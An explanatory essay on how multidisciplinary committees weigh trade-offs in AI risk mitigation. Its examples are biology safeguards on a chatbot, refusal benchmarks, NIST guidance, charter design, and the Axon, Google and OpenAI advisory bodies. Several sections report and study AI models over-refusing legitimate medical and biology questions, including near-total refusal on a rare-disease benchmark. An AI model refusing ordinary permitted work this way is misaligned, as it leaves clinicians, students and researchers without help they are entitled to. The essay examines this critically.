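# How committees of diverse stakeholders decide trade-offs in AI risk mitigation

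## What these committees decide and why it takes more than engineers

An AI governance committee is a standing group that reviews an organisation's AI systems and recommends or decides which safety measures those systems need. Companies that build AI models run such committees, as do hospitals and public agencies that use the models. Members usually come from several disciplines, such as engineering, law, security, ethics and the field where the system is used, and some committees add outsiders or members of the public.

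Much of these committees' work concerns technical mitigations. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) defines a mitigation as "an action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk". A technical mitigation does this by changing the AI system or the way people run it. Such changes usually take money or time, or reduce usefulness, accuracy or privacy. A trade-off is a choice in which more of one good thing means less of another, and the people who lose from it are often not the people who benefit. Both groups are stakeholders, a word that covers anyone who builds, uses, pays for or oversees a system, and anyone whom it affects.

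### One choice: how readily a chatbot refuses biology questions

In the summer of 2026, the AI company Anthropic had to decide how cautious Claude Fable 5, then its most capable public model, should be about biology. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's tests had found the model could give a would-be bioweapon maker "significant uplift". But the same knowledge is also useful in medicine. Researchers developing a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen they want to stop, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from toxins in snake venom.

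Anthropic screened requests with classifiers, small AI systems that flag risky content. When a classifier flagged a request, the product passed it to an older, less capable model, a switch Anthropic calls a fallback. How often a classifier flags requests depends on its rules and its threshold, the score at which it takes effect. A lower threshold catches more dangerous requests but also produces more false positives, harmless requests flagged by mistake.

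Anthropic chose a strict setting at launch and acknowledged that the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal". Users soon posted screenshots of refusals. NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026) collected complaints about blocked questions on caterpillars, mitochondria and open problems in cancer research.

Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, measured this drawback by giving Fable 5 and three other models the same medical test questions and counting refusals separately from wrong answers. Fable 5 refused 17.4% of the questions in MedQA, a set in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and 99.4% of those in RareBench, which asks for a diagnosis of a rare disease from a list of symptoms. The other models refused almost nothing on either.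 Fable 5 correctly answered 96.6% of the MedQA questions it didn't refuse, so the refusals did not reflect a lack of ability. When the refused RareBench cases were reworded more neutrally, Fable 5 answered only about 9% of them, and the researchers could not fully explain the pattern. They ran their tests through Anthropic's programming interface and found no sign that the fallback to a second model had taken effect.

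The strict setting hurts people with legitimate questions, such as medical students, doctors with a puzzling patient, and biologists. It protects people whom an attack would have hurt, but they will never know they benefited, so they don't post about it online.

In August 2026 Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in the company's testing. Students, clinicians and patients reading lab results benefited. Virologists, toxicologists and people who design molecules largely did not, because questions in those fields still triggered a fallback, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biology Safeguards* explains. The 85% figure measures the reduction in false positives but not the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after mitigation, although Anthropic did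 retest whether the new classifier still caught harmful content.

With no filter at all, every legitimate researcher would gain, and so would the rare person looking for a weapon.

### The main kinds of mitigation and what they cost

Filters are one of many possible mitigations. Saeri and colleagues extracted 831 distinct mitigations from 13 published frameworks, and many are policies or reporting duties rather than changes to a system. The technical mitigations that committees most often consider fall into six kinds.

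| Mitigation | How it works | What it typically costs |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model to refuse | Developers train the model to decline dangerous requests | The model also declines harmless requests that look similar, and a correction takes more training |
| Filters | A separate program screens requests or answers and blocks the ones it flags | False positives, plus some delay and computing expense on every request |
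| Monitoring | Software or staff watch how people use the system and look for misuse | Users give up some privacy, and staff spend hours on false alarms |
| Access limits | Only approved people, or approved purposes, get the full system | Legitimate users without the right credentials wait or go without, and vetting takes staff time |
| Privacy noise | Statisticians add measured random noise so that published results reveal little about any one person (differential privacy) | The results become less accurate, and small groups suffer most |
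| Human review | A person checks an output or approves an action before it takes effect | Wages and delay, and tired reviewers start to approve everything |

A safeguard can cause problems beyond the request it blocks. One refusal in the middle of a long analysis may cause an AI agent to fail the entire task. Filters can also lower a model's benchmark scores. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports scores with the safeguards switched on, and the company says the safeguards' interventions probably lowered some of them. On one test of computer use, a task on which the safeguards intervened scored zero.

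Committees also have to ask which layer of safeguards is blocking legitimate requests. In one set of legitimate biology tasks given to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the company's outer filter blocked 40%, while the model itself declined only 4% after reasoning about the request. Retraining the model to refuse less would have achieved very little.

### Questions of fact and questions of value

The GPT-5.5 figures come from *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026), which also illustrates the limits of measurement. *BioSecBench-Refusal* uses 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks that each conceal a hazard. In one routine task, the model was asked for peptides that would bind to a cobra toxin, the kind of work that leads to antivenom. In one hazardous task, it was asked to help produce an unnamed protein, and only someone who examined the attached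 sequence file would learn that it was a toxin.

Across 16 combinations of model and software, refusal rates ran from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Nearly every system refused legitimate tasks more often than tasks with concealed hazards. Systems that refused more of one kind also refused more of the other (correlation 0.91), which suggests that most were reacting to alarming words rather than to the biology.

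How much this filter catches, how many harmless requests it stops, and whether a different design would do better are factual questions. Engineers and biologists can answer them by testing, and the answers can make the choice easier. The data in *BioTIER* (2026), a set of test questions put to 52 leading models, indicate that a model can refuse more in the most dangerous areas without refusing more of biology in general. This seems to conflict with the high correlation that Wintermute and colleagues found, but they used a different test, deliberately choosing legitimate tasks that sound dangerous, where the trade-off is harshest.

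Suppose, with invented numbers, that a stricter threshold blocks 10,000 more harmless questions for every extra dangerous one it stops. A good test can establish that number but not whether it is too high, because that depends on how much a delayed diagnosis or an abandoned experiment matters compared with a small chance of a catastrophe. Wintermute and colleagues similarly argue that human values and governance norms set the acceptable level of risk, and that better detection does not settle what to refuse. They would hold a consumer chatbot and a restricted platform for verified scientists to different standards.

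Technical skill gives nobody special authority over that second kind of question. An expert in classifiers knows more than a patient about error rates, but not about how to weigh a sick child's needs against the remote chance of a disaster. Relying on experts is harder still when they work for the company that sells the system. The regulatory scholars Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, cited in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, argued that firms lack independence, are relatively weak on normative expertise, and represent few people beyond their economic stakeholders. These problems can exist even when a firm is sincere.

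Outsiders also bring facts. A metabolic specialist knows how it affects clinical work when a model refuses a RareBench question, and a content moderator knows how a monitoring tool changes a working day. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Gloria Washington of Howard University observed that organisations often involve affected communities only after something has gone wrong for them.

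The two kinds of question are harder to separate in practice than in theory. Before anyone could measure a refusal rate, 14 specialists had to decide which tasks counted as legitimate, and Wintermute and colleagues acknowledge that the routine tasks are not perfectly safe. A "false positive rate" therefore depends on somebody's judgement about what was harmless, and a committee that receives a single rate should ask who made that judgement.

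### The case against mixed committees

Some people would leave these decisions to specialists. The Knight essay cites scholars who argue that the companies that develop and use AI should manage its risks, because they have expertise and resources that governments cannot match. Their argument is about regulation, but it also applies to committees. The danger in the protein task was in a sequence file, and a lawyer or a patient representative could not have recognized it. They might have worried about the cobra toxin instead, which is the mistake the filters made. If every member had an equal say on such a question, the virologist's knowledge would count for only one vote in nine.

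The other complaint is that committees are slow. One that meets monthly can't respond in time if a method for getting round a filter starts to spread. And if the lay members defer to the most confident engineer, the committee only delays the decision.

The objection is right about detection and emergencies. It is much weaker against a committee that sets the policy in advance and lets specialists run the filter within it. The decision about Fable 5 was of this slower kind. Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules, with advice from internal and external experts. In reply to the objection, the Knight essay argues that developers' expertise is necessary but not sufficient. That seems fair, though it leaves each organisation to work out how much else it needs.

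### Four kinds of body

The most common arrangement is an internal committee of staff from different departments. *RAI Risk Committee*, a template from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO ("RAI" is responsible AI), describes a group that reviews, approves and monitors all of an organisation's AI projects. Its members know ethics, law, AI, software engineering and the field where the AI will be used. Staff know the systems and can meet at short notice, but they may have little experience of AI risk or may have a stake in the project they are reviewing. CSIRO therefore suggests adding at least one external member or setting up a separate external committee.

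The directors on a board committee answer for the company as a whole. They are better placed to decide how much risk the company will accept than to choose a classifier threshold, which few of them could evaluate. Their strength is that they can overrule the executives whose products are under review.

An external advisory board is made up of outsiders such as scientists, ethicists, former officials and representatives of affected groups. For the biology filter, it might include a virologist and a biosecurity specialist from rival institutions. The board makes recommendations but not the final decision. The organisation normally picks the members and controls what they see, so their independence varies a good deal.

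A citizens' jury is a small, roughly representative group of the public that hears evidence for several days, deliberates and votes. It suits questions of value, such as how much inconvenience to honest users is acceptable, but would be a poor judge of a classifier's error rate. At the National Academies workshop, Deep Ganguli of Anthropic described an online consultation using Polis, a website where members of the public propose and debate rules for how a model should behave. Polis can reach far more people than a jury, but its participants do not spend days questioning experts.

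An organisation can use more than one of these. A jury might say what the public will tolerate, the board committee might turn that into a limit, and the internal committee might then choose the filter that meets it.

### What the NIST framework asks for

The best-known official text on the subject in the United States is the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. Govern 3.1 is the provision usually cited for including different kinds of people in these decisions. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) states that decisions about AI risks throughout a system's life should be "informed by a diverse team", with diversity in, for example, demographics, disciplines, experience, expertise and backgrounds.

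The word "informed" suggests that the team advises, while a neighbouring provision, Govern 2.3, makes executive leadership responsible for decisions about risk. Neither provision prevents an organisation from giving its committee more power. When trade-offs arise, the framework treats measurement as a traceable basis for managers' decisions and lists possible responses, from recalibrating a system to removing it. It also says that analysis can reveal a trade-off but cannot settle how to resolve it, because that depends on the values at play in the context. The framework recommends that organisations make such choices openly and in a way they can justify.

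For Govern 3.1, NIST's companion Playbook suggests hiring for a range of expertise, seeking outside help where the organisation lacks it, and letting staff raise concerns without fear of reprisal. It also warns that unstated incentives can cancel the benefits of a diverse team if senior leaders are not committed. Under Govern 2.3, NIST mentions board committees as an option. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) adapts the framework for developers of large models. It more firmly advises them to set thresholds for unacceptable risk and to record the options they considered and the reasons for their choice.

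The text of Govern 3.1 may change. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion, and the heading above the provision includes all three terms. NIST is revising the framework, according to the notice on its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023).

Govern 3.1 has never specified how the team should decide. Neither it nor the Playbook's suggestions for it include a voting rule or a quorum. An organisation could follow it, assemble a diverse group, and still not know what happens when the virologist wants the filter tightened and the doctor wants it removed.

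## Setting the committee's authority

If the virologist wants the filter tightened and the doctor wants it removed, somebody needs to have settled in advance who decides. Organisations normally do this in a charter or bylaws, which set out the committee's purpose, what it can demand and what happens when management disagrees with it. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, in *How to design an AI ethics board*, go through the choices a company developing advanced AI has to make when it writes such a document. They conclude that no single design suits every company. They also see an ethics board as an extra layer of defence that mostly supports or duplicates work other parts of the company already do.

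### What the committee is for

Schuett and colleagues describe six jobs that a board might take on, alone or in combination. Among other things, it can advise the directors on strategy, including research priorities, partnerships and new investors. This advice reaches the people with the most power, but directors who care mainly about profit can ignore it. The board can also interpret the company's ethical principles, which are usually vague. This helps if the principles are public and staff take them seriously; otherwise they are mostly publicity. It can give whistleblowers a trusted contact, although a badly handled case could leave them worse off. It can review the company's overall risk management, but few members have an auditor's skills, and an internal audit department may already be doing the work.

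Overseeing releases and supporting risk assessments have more to do with mitigation. A board that oversees releases might decide to release a new model to approved users first. One that supports risk assessments might look for hazards the engineers missed, try to bypass a filter, or commission an outside test. Schuett and colleagues argue that the release decision is among the most important points at which to intervene, but a board needs expertise and time to do so well. They also warn that other teams may test less thoroughly if they expect the board to catch their mistakes. The charter should therefore state who runs the tests and who only checks them.

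### Inside or outside the company

Employees on an internal committee get information easily, but senior management can disband the committee at any time. A member who argues for an expensive safeguard may also be arguing against the person who decides on promotions.

An external board has a contract with the company, either as a separate legal entity or through its individual members. It is more independent than an internal board and its promises are more credible, but it gets information later. Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to accept an external board with real power, because it would reduce their own.

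One elaborate example is Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on content on Facebook and Instagram. Meta pays money into a trust several years in advance and appoints the trustees. The trust funds a separate company, which contracts the board's members. Meta therefore can't threaten to withhold next month's pay when it dislikes a ruling. Axon, which makes police equipment, had a simpler arrangement for its AI ethics board. It appointed the first members directly and paid each $5,000 a year, plus $5,000 for each meeting attended.

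Paying members gives the company some leverage over them, but unpaid members will rarely put in the hours that a difficult case requires. Funding the board several years ahead is a reasonable compromise. Schuett and colleagues favour having a special committee choose the first members and then letting the board choose their successors. They would allow dismissal only by a special majority and for a special reason, such as a breach of the code of conduct, and never because of how a member decided a case. These protections do little if the company can abolish the whole board, so the charter also needs a rule on abolition.

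### Four levels of power

A charter also has to settle what the committee's conclusion does. Most arrangements fall somewhere on this scale.

| Level | What management must do | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Listen, if the charter requires consultation | Members can be blunt, and executives remain answerable for the choice | Management can ignore the advice without explaining why |
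| Advice with a written answer | Reply with reasons before acting | A refusal leaves a record that directors and others can examine | The reply may be empty, and waiting for it takes time |
| A veto that senior management can lift | Stop, unless named executives or directors decide to go ahead | Going ahead requires a deliberate act by someone with a name | Overrides may become routine under commercial pressure |
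| A binding decision | Comply, or break a contract | The strongest commitment to safety, and the hardest to evade | Few companies will agree, and the members do not answer for the business |

Even binding powers give a committee limited authority over a company. The worst legal consequence for a company that defies an external board is liability under the contract, as Schuett and colleagues point out, so a rich company could decide to pay. An internal committee can hardly bind its employer. In 2023, the only ethics board Schuett and colleagues found with binding powers was Meta's, which used them to overrule content moderation decisions, a much smaller matter than whether to release a product.

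The important detail of a veto is who can lift it. Schuett and colleagues give the example of a contract that lets the directors override the ethics board if they reach the same voting majority. If the ethics board had voted eight to four, two-thirds of the directors would have to vote to override it, which is much harder than getting one executive to sign a form.

Requiring management to answer the committee in writing takes almost no power from management, which makes it the easiest improvement to negotiate. The requirement needs a deadline and a rule that the company cannot launch until it has replied.

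Purely advisory members have some informal power. They can publish their advice if their contracts allow it, or threaten to resign. Employees can write open letters and shareholders can complain. But a member can resign only once, and the committee then has one fewer critic of the company.

### Votes, timing and information

Small procedural rules can change what a committee can do. On a board of ten, a majority of all members is six votes, but if the charter counts only those present and seven attend, four votes are enough. Schuett and colleagues warn that requiring a very high majority or quorum (the minimum attendance for a valid vote) can bias a board towards inaction. A deadlock delays a release that needs the committee's approval, but lets through one that goes ahead unless the committee objects.

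It is also sensible to require the committee to review a system both at the design stage and just before release. At the design stage, engineers can still change the system cheaply, but members have little to go on except predictions. Just before release, members have test results, but the company has spent its money and may have promised customers a date. The charter should also require a review before any public announcement, because a chief executive will find it embarrassing to withdraw a product after announcing it.

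Committee members should be able to call a meeting themselves. If only the company can call one, the committee can't respond to an emergency that the company would rather handle alone. Meta's Oversight Board requires eight weeks' notice for an in-person meeting but normally only two days for a remote one.

Limited information is probably the most common weakness of external bodies. They depend on public sources and on what the company shares, and the company may leave things out, send them late or bury them in a long document. Schuett and colleagues suggest that members combine several sources, including formal requests for documents, conversations with trusted employees, and reports from internal auditors or outside assessors. Whistleblowers can also help, although their accounts may be too negative and management's too positive. A committee reviewing a biology filter could demand the error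 rates for each group of users and the designs the engineers rejected. With a budget for outside experts, it could check the answers, though it might pay to repeat an audit the company has already commissioned.

### Axon's vote on Taser drones

Axon makes body cameras and the Taser, an electric-shock weapon that most American police forces use. Its AI Ethics Board had twelve members, including academics, civil-liberties advocates and two former police chiefs. In 2021 the company told the board that it planned a Taser that could be attached to a drone or a robot. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed et al., 2023) describes the year of work that followed.

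The board considered only the use its members found most persuasive, against an armed suspect whom officers could not safely approach. A Taser reaches 25 feet at most, so police in that situation often use a gun. The members designed a pilot project with the safeguards they thought most likely to work, then voted on whether it should go ahead, rather than debating armed drones in general. A supervisor would have to unlock the weapon before an officer could fire it. Legislators would have to authorise its use, and Axon could disable the drones of a police force that misused them.

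Axon was willing to build in safeguards and paid for a review of research on whether Tasers reduce violence. The results were mixed. In one Chicago study, police use of force rose by 10% overall after officers received Tasers, with no matching fall in firearm use. A British study found that officers used force 23% more often on shifts that included someone with a Taser, although the Tasers were not randomly assigned.

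In May 2022 the board voted eight to four against the pilot. All twelve members took seriously the possibility that it would save lives, since American police had shot and killed more than a thousand people in the previous year. The four in favour thought the safeguards reduced the dangers enough to justify a trial in a few cities. The eight against doubted that the safeguards would work across some 18,000 police agencies of very uneven quality, where officers dismissed by one agency often find work at another. More engineering could not have answered that objection. Eight out of twelve is 66.7%, so a charter that required 67% for a rejection would have left the board with no position.

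On 24 May a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas. A week later an Axon employee told the board's chair, law professor Barry Friedman, by email that the company would develop the drones anyway and present them as an answer to school shootings. The board had about 48 hours to respond, according to Protocol's *It scares the living daylights out of a lot of us* (2022). Friedman repeatedly urged the company to wait. On 2 June Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced the plan in a press release that mentioned the board's opposition about 1,200 words in. The board had not yet explained its vote to the company, and it had never evaluated drones in schools.

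That Sunday a member, Wael Abd-Almageed, told Reuters that he and eight colleagues were resigning. Smith then said that Axon was pausing the project "in light of feedback", as Al Arabiya's *Axon halts Taser drone work* (2022) reported. The nine published their reasons on Monday 6 June in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022). They wrote that they had always known they were only advisers and had seen Axon reject their advice before, but they could not accept that the company had rushed ahead and bypassed its commitment to consult them.

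Smith said he had gone public to start a wider discussion. He conceded that the company had moved quickly, and he called the school drone "an idea, not a product", according to Government Fleet.

A binding vote might not have prevented this. The members had voted on a police pilot, and the announcement concerned schools, so Axon could have argued that the decision didn't apply. A better consultation rule might have done more. Friedman told The Markup (2023) that the board's operating principles already required Axon to consult the board before going public, but two days' warning of a finished plan is hardly consultation. A minimum notice period and a ban on announcements until the company had answered the board's advice would have addressed the problem directly.

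The resignations produced a pause, but they also led the board to disband soon afterwards. In late 2022, Axon announced a new council to comment on a limited number of products. By January 2023, Friedman and colleagues reported, Smith was talking to teachers, policymakers and the public to try to make armed drones more acceptable. The former members could still publish their reasoning, but their confidentiality agreements limited them to product details that Axon had already made public.

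### Google's council, which never met

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. Kent Walker, then Google's head of global affairs, presented it in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) as a complement to the internal structures that applied the company's AI principles. According to MIT Technology Review, the council's eight members would meet four times a year and write reports with feedback on the company's AI projects.

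Two of the appointments were immediately controversial. Dyan Gibbens ran a company that developed autonomous systems for the defence industry, and thousands of Google employees had earlier protested against Google's work on AI for military drones. Kay Coles James was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Kowitt's *Google Workers Want Heritage Foundation President with ‘Anti-LGBTQ’ Views Off A.I. Council* (2019) reported that a group of employees published an open letter on 1 April demanding her removal because of what they called her anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ and anti-immigrant views. The privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti had by then declined his seat, according to AIwire's *Ethical Dispute Ends Google’s AI Ethics Panel* (2019).

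Google ended the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it. In a note added to Walker's post, the company said the council could not function as intended "in the current environment" and promised to find other ways of getting outside opinions.

Google could close the council by adding a paragraph to a web page, and it did so before anyone found out whether the council's advice would have mattered. The council failed at the appointment stage, which is why Schuett and colleagues want someone with enough time and expertise to choose the first members. Choosing members who disagree with each other is also difficult, and a more careful process might still have led to a dispute over James, but that dispute could at least have happened before Google published the eight names.

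### OpenAI's advisers and erotic chats

OpenAI introduced its council in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (14 October 2025). The members worked in fields such as psychology, psychiatry and child development. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* puts their number at eight. Their task was to advise, ask questions and help define healthy interactions with AI. OpenAI kept the authority to decide, writing, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make."

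In the same month, the chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotic conversations for adults. To keep children out, the company was building a system that estimated a user's age. A stricter setting would exclude more children but also more adults.

*OpenAI's Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*, a Wall Street Journal account carried by Hindustan Times, describes the council's reaction. Members had already expressed strong reservations when OpenAI told them it was going ahead. At a meeting in January 2026 they were unanimous, according to people familiar with the matter, and warned that erotic chats could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways in. At one point the age system classified minors as adults about 12% of the time. ChatGPT had roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, so that error rate across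 the whole group would have let in 12 million of them.

Altman defended the plan by arguing that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" (Fortune, 2025) and comparing it to age limits for films. Some staff worried that a ban on erotica relied on the same logic once used to suppress LGBT content. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the age system performed about as well as others in the industry and would never be perfect, and that the company had a plan to monitor long-term effects. Altman had also suggested that explicit content would probably increase growth and revenue.

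In early March OpenAI postponed the launch, saying that other products took priority, but it still intended to release the feature. Later that month it put the plan on hold indefinitely. According to Inquirer's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot*, the company wanted to do long-term research on sexually explicit conversations and emotional attachment before deciding. In September 2026 there was still no launch date and the restrictions remained, according to *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) in the Brazilian newspaper column Crítica.

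OpenAI ended up roughly where its advisers had wanted it, but it is hard to tell how much they influenced the decision. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that staff and investors had objected too. The age system also had problems, and OpenAI was cutting back on side projects. The council's unanimous warning in January did not stop the plan by itself. Timing may have weakened the warning, because Altman announced the plan in the month the council began its formal work, so members were arguing against a public promise from the start.

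Their advice seems to have had more influence on the details of smaller features. OpenAI credits individual members with helping it decide which parental controls to build first and how to word the alert that parents receive when a teenager may be in distress. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published a month after the tense meeting, reports that the company was still working with the council, this time on a trusted-contact feature for adult users.

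### The case for advice without control

There are decent arguments against giving every committee binding power, even after what happened at Axon and OpenAI. Executives run the company, and directors, courts and the public can hold them to account. Axon's ethics board had two official meetings a year. If such a group could order a product's release or cancellation, an executive could blame it when something went wrong, even though its members lacked the staff and information to prevent the harm.

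Outsiders may also speak more freely when they don't control the outcome. Smith made this argument about Axon's board, which he wrote was meant to bring in views sceptical of the police. If the board had governing rights, he would have to balance it with more members who favoured the police, defeating its purpose. His argument is reasonable because an adviser can press one concern as hard as it deserves, without having to weigh everything else as someone with a deciding vote must. But it doesn't justify going public with a plan before the sceptics have explained their views.

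Advice sometimes works. The nine members who resigned from Axon's board credited the board with keeping facial recognition out of the company's products and getting the company to withdraw a tool for collecting data from social media. Few companies would agree to a board with binding power, so such a board might never have existed to give that advice.

The argument from accountability, however, holds only if people can find out what advice an executive rejected and why. That favours the written answer over plain advice. The argument also allows a veto that the directors can lift, because a director who votes to lift it is clearly responsible for what follows. For most external committees, a written answer on ordinary questions and a liftable veto on the most serious ones would keep the advantages of advisory status and make the advice harder to ignore. Binding decisions suit narrow, repeated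 questions, such as whether a particular post should stay up, where one mistake does limited damage. Staff bodies that review releases, such as OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group, need different protections because their members work for the people they advise.

All these powers depend on who can amend the charter. If management can amend it alone, it can make the committee's veto advisory when the veto becomes inconvenient, and a new government may do the same at a public agency. The charter can require the committee's consent to any change in its powers. If management refuses that, the charter can instead require public notice months in advance, which would at least give members time to object while they still hold their seats.

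## Choosing who takes part

To fill the seats a charter creates, organisers can list the judgements the decision requires and look for someone who can make each one. This is more reliable than starting with people they already know, such as the head of legal, a senior engineer or a professor the chief executive has met.

### From judgements to people

A committee deciding whether to make a chatbot's biology filter stricter has to make at least seven separate judgements.

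| Judgement | Who can make it | What it means for the biology filter |
|---|---|---|
| What will the change do to the system? | System engineer | Whether a stricter threshold slows answers or interrupts long tasks |
| How would someone get round it? | Security specialist | Whether an attacker could split a dangerous question into harmless parts |
| What will it do to people's work? | Practitioner in the field of use | Which of the blocked questions a virologist asks every week |
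| What does the law require or forbid? | Lawyer | Whether the company may check users' credentials and store their questions |
| Who bears the cost, and is that fair? | Ethicist | Whether patients with rare diseases should lose the most |
| Can staff run it every day? | Operations manager | Who answers appeals, and how quickly |
| What is it like to be on the receiving end? | Affected people | What a patient does after the chatbot refuses to explain a lab result |

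The guide *Building Data and AI Ethics Committees* groups members into five categories: technical, ethical, legal and subject-matter experts, and citizen participants. Security and operations staff deserve their own seats because the engineer who designed a filter is badly placed to foresee how it will fail and probably won't be answering appeals.

According to the guide, technical experts must also make sure that everyone else understands the system, and lawyers should point out which issues the law does not cover as well as which it does. The guide allows one person to fill two roles, which small organisations will need. Its example is a citizen representative who is also the ethics expert. This is a poor combination, because an ethicist can explain why an unexplained refusal is unfair but may never have received one.

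A committee can assess candidates by asking what mistakes each would notice that the other members would miss. A third machine-learning engineer will probably notice the same things as the first two. If the committee needs someone's judgement only once a year, it can invite them when needed instead of giving them a permanent seat. Schuett and colleagues report that Microsoft's AETHER Committee, an internal group that advises the company's leaders on AI, regularly invites engineers to its working groups.

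Senior people help a committee that can only advise, because directors take them more seriously, but junior staff often do the actual work. Schuett and colleagues also mention "celebrities", whom a company could use for publicity. However, a celebrity who can't make any of the seven judgements takes up a seat that could go to someone who can.

### Whether diverse groups decide better

People who argue for mixed groups often cite a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page, usually summarised as "diversity trumps ability". It describes a group searching for the best answer to a problem. Every possible answer has a value from 0 to 1, and exactly one has the value 1. Each member of the group is represented by a rule that either keeps the current answer or replaces it with a better one. The members take turns until nobody can improve the answer.

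The theorem also assumes that each solver sometimes gets stuck before reaching the best answer, but that for every answer short of the best, at least one solver in the pool can improve it. The pool contains unlimited copies of each solver, and one type of solver is better on average than all the others. Under these conditions, a large enough group drawn at random will outperform a group of the best individual performers.

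A small example from Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, illustrates the mechanism. It has four possible answers and three solvers, and each cell shows the answer a solver moves to from a given starting answer.

| Current answer | Value | Solver 1 | Solver 2 | Solver 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.25 | b | stays | b |
| b | 0.50 | stays | c | stays |
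| c | 0.75 | d | stays | stays |
| d | 1.00 | stays | stays | stays |

If every starting answer is equally likely, Solver 1 ends with an average value of 0.75 and the other two with about 0.69 each. Ten copies of Solver 1 still average 0.75, because they all get stuck at b. But Solvers 1 and 2 together always reach the best answer. Starting from a, Solver 1 moves to b, Solver 2 then moves to c, and Solver 1 moves to d.

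Even the two weaker solvers together average about 0.81, which is better than any number of copies of the strongest one. They can never get from c to d, though, because only Solver 1 knows that step. The example therefore supports both sides of the argument, since differences among members help a group but can't make up for the lack of a necessary skill.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson published a critique of the theorem in 2014. According to Romaniega, she used examples to show how simple its content is, questioned the role of the accompanying computer simulations, and found that it lacked a necessary condition that no two answers have the same value. Without this condition, one solver could replace an answer with an equally good one, another could change it back, and the group would never settle on either. Other scholars have since defended Hong and Page, particularly over the simulations.

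Romaniega takes the critique further. The group of top performers loses largely because it consists of identical copies, which no employer would hire. When he removes the copies and changes some other assumptions, he proves a similar theorem in which ability beats diversity. His theorem also depends on its assumptions, so it does not show that a real committee should recruit only the most able people, and he doesn't claim that it does. He calls diversity one important factor among others.

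For an AI governance committee, the theorem's most damaging assumption is that all the solvers agree on how good each answer is. A virologist and a doctor may disagree about a filter because they value its effects differently. The theorem also assumes that nobody ever makes an answer worse. Together with the other conditions, this means that the random group always agrees on the correct answer, which real committees often fail to do.

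Research on real teams finds that more diverse teams perform slightly better on average. Across more than 600 reports, the average correlation between a team's diversity and its performance is positive but below 0.1, whether the diversity is demographic, job-related or in ways of thinking. Diversity therefore accounts for less than 1% of the variation in performance. The link is somewhat stronger for complex or creative tasks, and decisions about AI mitigations are often complex.

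*Reviewing and Revisiting the Processes and Emergent States Underlying Team Diversity Effects* (Reinert et al., 2024) observes that diversity can both benefit and impede a team. Members with different backgrounds bring different information, but they may also divide into camps. A group can also easily fail to discuss something that only one member knows, so a committee that recruits a virologist may still not hear about a problem that only the virologist has noticed.

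This evidence gives an organisation little reason to expect better decisions just because its committee looks varied. It better supports recruiting people for specific skills the committee lacks. People affected by the decisions also have a claim to take part, whether or not they improve the team's performance, because they will live with the results.

### Size, terms, conflicts and pay

The AI ethics boards that Schuett and colleagues compared in 2023 had between 7 and 22 members. Larger boards can handle more cases and include more perspectives, but discussion and agreement are easier on smaller ones. In a two-hour meeting, each member of a 20-person board has six minutes to speak, compared with fifteen on a board of eight. Schuett and colleagues suggest adding members as the workload grows. For a committee that needs the seven judgements above, eight to ten people seems about right, because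 it allows for an absence or two. A very large organisation might run several committees, and the *Building Data and AI Ethics Committees* guide suggests a further committee drawn from their members to keep standards consistent.

Members of Meta's Oversight Board serve three-year terms that can be renewed twice, so they may stay for nine years. Long terms give people time to learn how the systems work, but members who stay for years may come to think like the staff. Staggering the terms keeps all the members from leaving at once.

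Almost everyone who knows an AI system well has some connection to it. The engineer may have built it, the consultant may hope for another contract, and the patients' group may take money from the supplier. Schuett and colleagues say members with a conflict of interest must abstain from voting, and warn that a single conflict has more influence on a small board. Members should therefore declare their interests before each case, and anyone with a conflict should answer questions and leave before the others discuss it.

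The guide says that conflicts of interest can be unintentional. Like CSIRO's template, it recommends at least one outside member, which is common on committees that oversee animal and stem-cell research. It also suggests banning retaliation against members and giving them some anonymity by having one member report the committee's decision and keeping individual votes secret. Anonymity protects a junior employee who votes against a launch, but makes it harder for outsiders to see whether someone with a conflict voted. The committee could publish the vote count, members' declared interests and the number of abstentions, without attaching names to votes.

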